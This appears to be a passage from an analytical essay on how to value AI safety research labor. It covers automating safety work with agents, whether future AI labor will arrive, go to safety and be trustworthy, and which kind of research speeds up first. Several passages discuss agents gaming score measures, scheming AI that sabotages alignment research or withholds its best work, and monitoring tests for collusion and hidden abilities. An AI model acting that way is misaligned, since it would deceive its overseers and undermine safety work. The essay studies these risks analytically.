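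His other examples include agents that search for situations in which a model behaves badly, agents that look for dangerous concepts inside a model, and systems that turn large collections of data into realistic tests. Such work usually has a measurable goal, such as increasing the number of serious failures the agents find. Hobbhahn calls automated conceptual research the "holy grail", but he says current models struggle with it and expects many such grants to fail early. Most of the money would therefore probably go to outcome-gradable work, where agents are already most useful. This would be a good investment if that work could use much more labor, but it would do little for the kinds of work in the other rows of the table.

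At $4 an hour, $100 million buys 25 million agent-hours, enough to run about 2,850 agents for a year. That is 12,000 FTE by clock parity and about 320 by wage parity. It would also pay for the agents in about 104,000 runs like those in the August experiment. Returns diminished so quickly within those runs that repeating them on the same ten failures would be pointless. Using a grant of this size well would require thousands of new problems with trustworthy scores, or problems on which further effort keeps producing gains for much longer. Hobbhahn chose monitoring partly because he thinks it has high returns to scale, and a funder should probably test that claim first.

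The most common worry is that agents would learn to raise the score without making anything safer. One commenter pointed out that $100 million is a considerable share of the money available to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, so doing well on the chosen measure would have to mean solving a considerable part of the problem. Few measures are that good. Hobbhahn accepts that gaming is possible and suggests looking for more robust measures. If agents game every one of them, he says, the funder will have learned something and should probably end the program. That answer is reasonable if the funder discovers the gaming after spending $1 million, but much less reassuring if the discovery comes only at the end.

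Another objection is that funders have too few people to choose and oversee grants. A commenter cited Coefficient Giving as saying that it is limited by its capacity to allocate money rather than by how much it has. Staff who spent time on grants for automated research would have less time for other grants, so organizations that never competed with Hobbhahn's projects for money could still lose funding. One large grant may take less staff time per dollar than a hundred smaller ones, but somebody still has to judge whether the score is meaningful, and people who can do that are probably scarce.

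Commenters also asked what an outside group could offer that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't, since those teams have the best models and plenty of compute. An outside group could offer independence and an obligation to publish. Another commenter feared that each recipient would work alone on its own measure, and preferred open collaboration among academics, companies and independent researchers. Funders could partly prevent this isolation by requiring recipients to share their benchmarks and failed attempts, much as the agents in Anthropic's experiments shared a forum and a leaderboard.

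A funder could test Hobbhahn's idea before committing the whole sum. For $1 million, it could pay for the agents in about 1,000 runs of the August size and have outside researchers test the winning methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen. If the gains held up and were still growing with the number of agent-hours, the case for spending the next $99 million would be much stronger.

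## Should AI labor expected in the future be counted now?

Every estimate of R so far describes the resources in use at one time. If a problem has a deadline, one can instead add up all the work that people and agents will do before it. For AI safety, the deadline would be the arrival of systems too powerful to control. If 1,100 people work for three years, they contribute 3,300 researcher-years. If AI also does the work of 50,000 researchers in the final year, the total is 53,300 researcher-years, and people have done 6% of the work.

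### Present and lifetime resources

With logarithmic returns, one more researcher-year is worth k/R, where R here is the lifetime total. In this example, the AI labor cuts that value to 6% of what it would otherwise be. The present headcount is 1,100 with or without that labor, so it does not reflect the drop.

The lifetime total matters because early work changes what later workers do. If someone solves a problem today, whoever would have solved it next year works on another one instead, which in turn frees someone else to move on. By the deadline, the field has solved only one extra problem, the least valuable of those it solved. That reasoning fails when early results are useful immediately, such as by improving the safety of models already in use, or when later workers couldn't have done the same work.

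Both measures produce the same result for a field of constant size, but they diverge when the field grows, even at an ordinary rate. Over ten years, a field of 1,100 people contributes 11,000 researcher-years if its size stays constant, but about 30,000 if it grows by 21% a year, McAleese's fitted rate for technical staff. One more researcher-year is then worth 37% as much as it would be without growth. AI labor could have a similar but much larger and faster effect.

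### The argument that present work will be obsolete

Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that safety researchers should hardly bother working now:

1. AI research labor far larger than today's human effort will arrive before the deadline.
2. Much of it will go to safety.
3. People will be able to trust its results.
4. It will be able to replace what researchers do now.
5. So one more year of human research now adds almost nothing.

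Hobbhahn accepts something close to this in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. He expects AI systems as good as top safety researchers to overtake almost all the preparation people do today. He still wants people to start immediately, because a lead of even a few months would let each AI system help make the next one safer.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%.

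### Whether the labor arrives in time

Ajeya Cotra of METR, formerly a senior advisor at Coefficient Giving, discussed AI companies' safety plans in the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (Wiblin, 2026). The plans depend on a period when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. She thinks this period might last about 12 months by default. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, nobody would have time to use it for safety.

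The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, calls this period the "sweet spot" and doubts that we can count on having one for long. But in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he argues that an AI able to take control from people could probably also do alignment research as well as top human experts. So someone will likely have such labor before the deadline, though perhaps only briefly. If AI did the work of 50,000 researchers for one month, it would contribute about 4,200 researcher-years, and the 3,300 contributed by people would be 44% of the total.

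The date is uncertain too. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to determine when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. A lifetime total based on a single date ignores this uncertainty.

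Policy could also lengthen the transition. Cotra would rather spread it over 10 or 20 years, and in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote AI 2027, proposes roughly a decade of slower development. Ten years of AI labor at the 50,000 level would reduce the 3,300 researcher-years to 0.7% of the total. A successful slowdown would therefore make the world safer but make most research done now matter less.

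### Whether it goes to safety

Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they won't move much AI labor to safety. Competition will push them to keep their agents on capabilities, and at the time of her October 2025 interview, none had committed a particular share of AI labor to safety. In an example from the 80,000 Hours transcript, a company has AI labor equivalent to 100,000 people and puts perhaps 100 of them on safety. That would add only 100 researcher-years in the final year, and humans would still account for 97% of the total.

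Her example may be too pessimistic. Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026, which is 60 times the share in her example. But that figure is only a measurement, and Anthropic could lower the share under pressure.

Persuading a company to move one more percentage point of 100,000 AI workers to safety would add 1,000 researcher-years a year, nearly as much as the whole human field supplies. Cotra and Wiblin discuss an agreement among companies to spend half their compute on safety, but Cotra expects antitrust law to get in the way. A legal requirement would need regulators with enough technical knowledge to judge what counts as safety research. She hopes companies will raise the share gradually, so that they don't have to redirect everything at the last moment.

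Funders could buy some future AI labor themselves. Cotra says more than 80% of her organization's grant money paid for people, and that within a few years most of it might go to AI. If so, part of what a donor saves now would later pay for AI labor.

However, that labor may be expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter, points out that if one H100 chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current engineering wages, 15 times its recent price. At that rent, $100 million would pay for 400 chips for a year, instead of about 6,000 at the recent price. Patel's figure assumes that chips stay scarce enough for their owners to charge what the work is worth. If they do, a safety group that saves its money to buy labor later may get much less than it expects.

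### Whether people can trust it

Carlsmith wants AI to do safety research largely because it will also do capabilities research. He describes two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the second, AI that people can use safely helps them prepare for the next system, through alignment research, better estimates of risk, or better ways to hold development back. If safety research has to rely on slow, scarce human labor while capabilities research doesn't, he expects disaster unless development slows a great deal or the alignment problem turns out to be easy.

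His immediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would itself qualify. So people might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never build an aligned superintelligence on their own.

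This goal exposes a gap in the obsolescence argument. Trustworthy AI researchers can't help with the work of making them trustworthy, because their labor becomes available only after that work is done. People and weaker AI systems have to do it, so R doesn't include the 50,000 for that part of the problem.

Carlsmith lists several ways the effort could fail:

- Even unlimited research at the level of top human experts might not solve alignment.
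- It might be enough in principle, but people might run out of time or spend too little compute, money and staff on it.
- The AI systems might be scheming, and either sabotage the research or deliberately withhold their best work.
- Systems that aren't scheming might still do poor research because people can't evaluate it, have too few examples to train on, or haven't put in the tedious work of setting the systems up.

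Carlsmith gives the most attention to evaluation. He distinguishes research that improves a clear metric, research that people judge by experiments or mathematical proof, and conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. People have a good record of judging the second kind and a poor record with the third. Much alignment research is experimental, and he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances. AI could also help people judge conceptual work by running many experiments on evaluation methods.

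He is also somewhat reassured that companies have a commercial reason to work on similar evaluation problems, since they need to solve them to automate other valuable work. But they might solve them too late to help with alignment, and a scheming AI could perform well in other fields while sabotaging alignment research.

Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with scheming. It might not arise in the systems people want to use, people might detect and prevent it, or they might get good research out of scheming systems anyway. He calls the last option scary and thinks it would require very strong checks on each piece of work. Experimental work is easier to check this way than conceptual work, so future AI labor should count for more on experimental problems.

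Carlsmith describes the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, as believing that neither ordinary researchers nor AI can make enough progress on alignment. In their view, people would first have to enhance human intelligence, probably during a long pause in AI development. Anyone who agrees would count future AI labor on alignment at close to zero.

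Carlsmith thinks success is possible but calls failure on any of these fronts "unfortunately plausible". The head of Resolution, a new research nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that he thinks the companies' plans could work, though nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up capabilities research before safety research, the deadline will move closer while the safety workforce is still mostly human. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example in which capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030 and alignment research does so in 2032. In those two years, capabilities would advance as much as they would in 20 years at today's pace, while alignment would advance by perhaps two years' worth or a little more.

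To forecast the order, the post's author rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, using a scale of 1 to 10. A higher rating means AI can speed up the work more easily. The author combined personal judgments with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighting the personal judgments five to three. The table shows the average ratings for each group.

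| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
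| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author concludes that most capabilities research will speed up first. The highest scores went to the software that turns models into agents (7.35) and to more efficient training (7.09), and the lowest to alignment theory (4.04). But research on better algorithms for initial training scored 5.37, below safety research on interpretability, control of untrusted AI and tests for dangerous capabilities, because it needs so much compute.

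The forecast depends heavily on two factors that nearly cancel out. Capabilities research has much clearer feedback, but compute limits it more. Doubling the weight on compute would shrink the gap between the groups from 1.24 points to 0.15. The author spent about a week on the forecast, is quite uncertain about the weights, and leaves out how well each kind of work can be done in parallel. A gap in scores can't be converted into a number of years.

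One commenter objected that AI might well not be scheming, in which case alignment research could keep pace. The author agreed that separate forecasts with and without scheming would be better, but found that removing the factor didn't change the conclusion. The commenter also argued that tasks in capabilities research will get longer. Once AI can do week-long tasks, testing a new model on them will take a long time, while much alignment research can still use short tasks. The author was willing to defer on this point, but even if every safety area scored 10 for task length and every capabilities area scored 1, capabilities would stay slightly ahead at the current weights.

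A comment on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a more basic reason to expect capabilities research to be automated before alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by measures such as revenue or chip production, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong, and a serious failure may be permanent. Cotra also worries about an unlucky order, in which AI is excellent at improving AI but bad at everything else. She is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles other machine-learning research.

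Companies can choose whether to use a new model for safety or capabilities research first. The forum post proposes that they spend a month using each new model for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. If the model could do the work of 100,000 people, it would contribute about 8,300 researcher-years in that month, more than seven times what human safety researchers do in a year.

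### What later labor needs from earlier work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when to work on risks that threaten humanity's whole future. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People far from a threat can't see it clearly, so they may study the wrong problem, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with work that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done then could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

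But some work is better done early. Changes of direction and lasting improvements in skills and organizations help more the sooner they happen. Early recruiting can produce much more labor later. Ord thought using labor for growth or better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. Some research also has to happen in sequence, although he was least sure how many extra years this justified.

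He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, because surveys then put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. With three years left, nearsightedness is a weaker reason to delay, because the systems researchers can study now are probably more like the dangerous ones. Recruiting also has less time to expand the field. A field growing at 21% a year becomes 1.8 times as large in three years and more than 100 times as large in 25. Changing direction is still valuable, however, because the AI labor that people could direct toward safety may grow much faster than the human field.

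Hobbhahn argues for starting now mainly so that everything is ready. He thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out. Simply telling a powerful AI to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan, he argues, because people need to know in advance which problems to give it and how to recognize a good answer. He suggests writing detailed research proposals that agents can carry out and developing measures that are hard to game, since agents may produce thousands of ideas that people have little time to review.

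He would also build processes that a new model can join as soon as it is ready. One example is monitoring, where a model that people have reason to trust watches a more capable one. Before the new model arrives, researchers would prepare tests of whether it colludes with other models, hides its abilities or has dangerous goals. If it passed, they could put it to work almost immediately. If setup took three months of a 12-month period and the AI labor did nothing useful in the meantime, the delay would waste 12,500 of the 50,000 researcher-years. The loss would be smaller if the agents could do the setup themselves.

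Future AI labor is a poor substitute for an early start on work that more thinking can't speed up. Hobbhahn mentions physical security, organizational culture and winning a company's support for safety work that needs a lot of compute. Cotra adds stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, and public agreement on ideas such as a treaty to slow AI.

### Putting uncertain labor into the estimate

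Future labor shouldn't be added to the present R, which describes work that is already happening. It belongs in a separate estimate of the lifetime total, and only for work that the future labor could replace. Let H be the human researcher-years before the deadline. For each possible outcome i, let pᵢ be its probability, Aᵢ the AI researcher-years spent on safety, and uᵢ the usable share of them, meaning work that is good enough to rely on and can replace what people do now. The expected value of one more researcher-year is

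k × [p₁/(H + u₁A₁) + p₂/(H + u₂A₂) + …].

The usable share of AI labor reduces the amount of labor counted in each outcome, and the probabilities should then weight the value in each outcome, not the amount of labor. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 50,000 usable AI researcher-years and a 50% chance of none. With 3,300 human researcher-years, one more human researcher-year is worth 6% of its value without AI labor in the first case and 100% in the second, which averages 53%. Averaging the labor totals first gives 28,300 researcher-years and understates the value at 12%.

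The same method works with more outcomes. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out today's agents.

| Outcome | Probability | Usable AI researcher-years | Lifetime total | Value of one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor arrives too late | 30% | 0 | 3,300 | 100% |
| It arrives, but little goes to safety | 30% | 100 | 3,400 | 97% |
| 50,000 go to safety, a fifth usable | 25% | 10,000 | 13,300 | 25% |
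| 50,000 go to safety, all usable | 15% | 50,000 | 53,300 | 6% |
| Average | | 10,030 | 13,330 | 66% |

The correct answer is 66%. Dividing 3,300 by the average total gives 25% because the last outcome greatly raises the average, even though it has only a 15% chance.

The calculation assumes that k is the same in every outcome. But if AI labor arrives too late because capabilities advance suddenly, human research might not be enough to help either. If research is worth half as much in the first two outcomes for reasons like this, the average falls to 37%. H would also change if humans had longer to work before the deadline.

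The 66% applies to research that AI could later replace. Preparation, such as writing benchmarks, might instead increase the usable share in the third outcome. If it does nothing in the other outcomes, each researcher-year of preparation would have to make about 11 more AI researcher-years usable in the third to be worth as much as a year of direct research. For 100 researcher-years of preparation, that means raising the usable share from 20% to about 22%. This seems achievable, given how much the agents in Anthropic's experiments depended on benchmarks that people had chosen, but nobody has measured the effect. Someone who thinks AI labor will probably arrive too late should put more weight on direct research.
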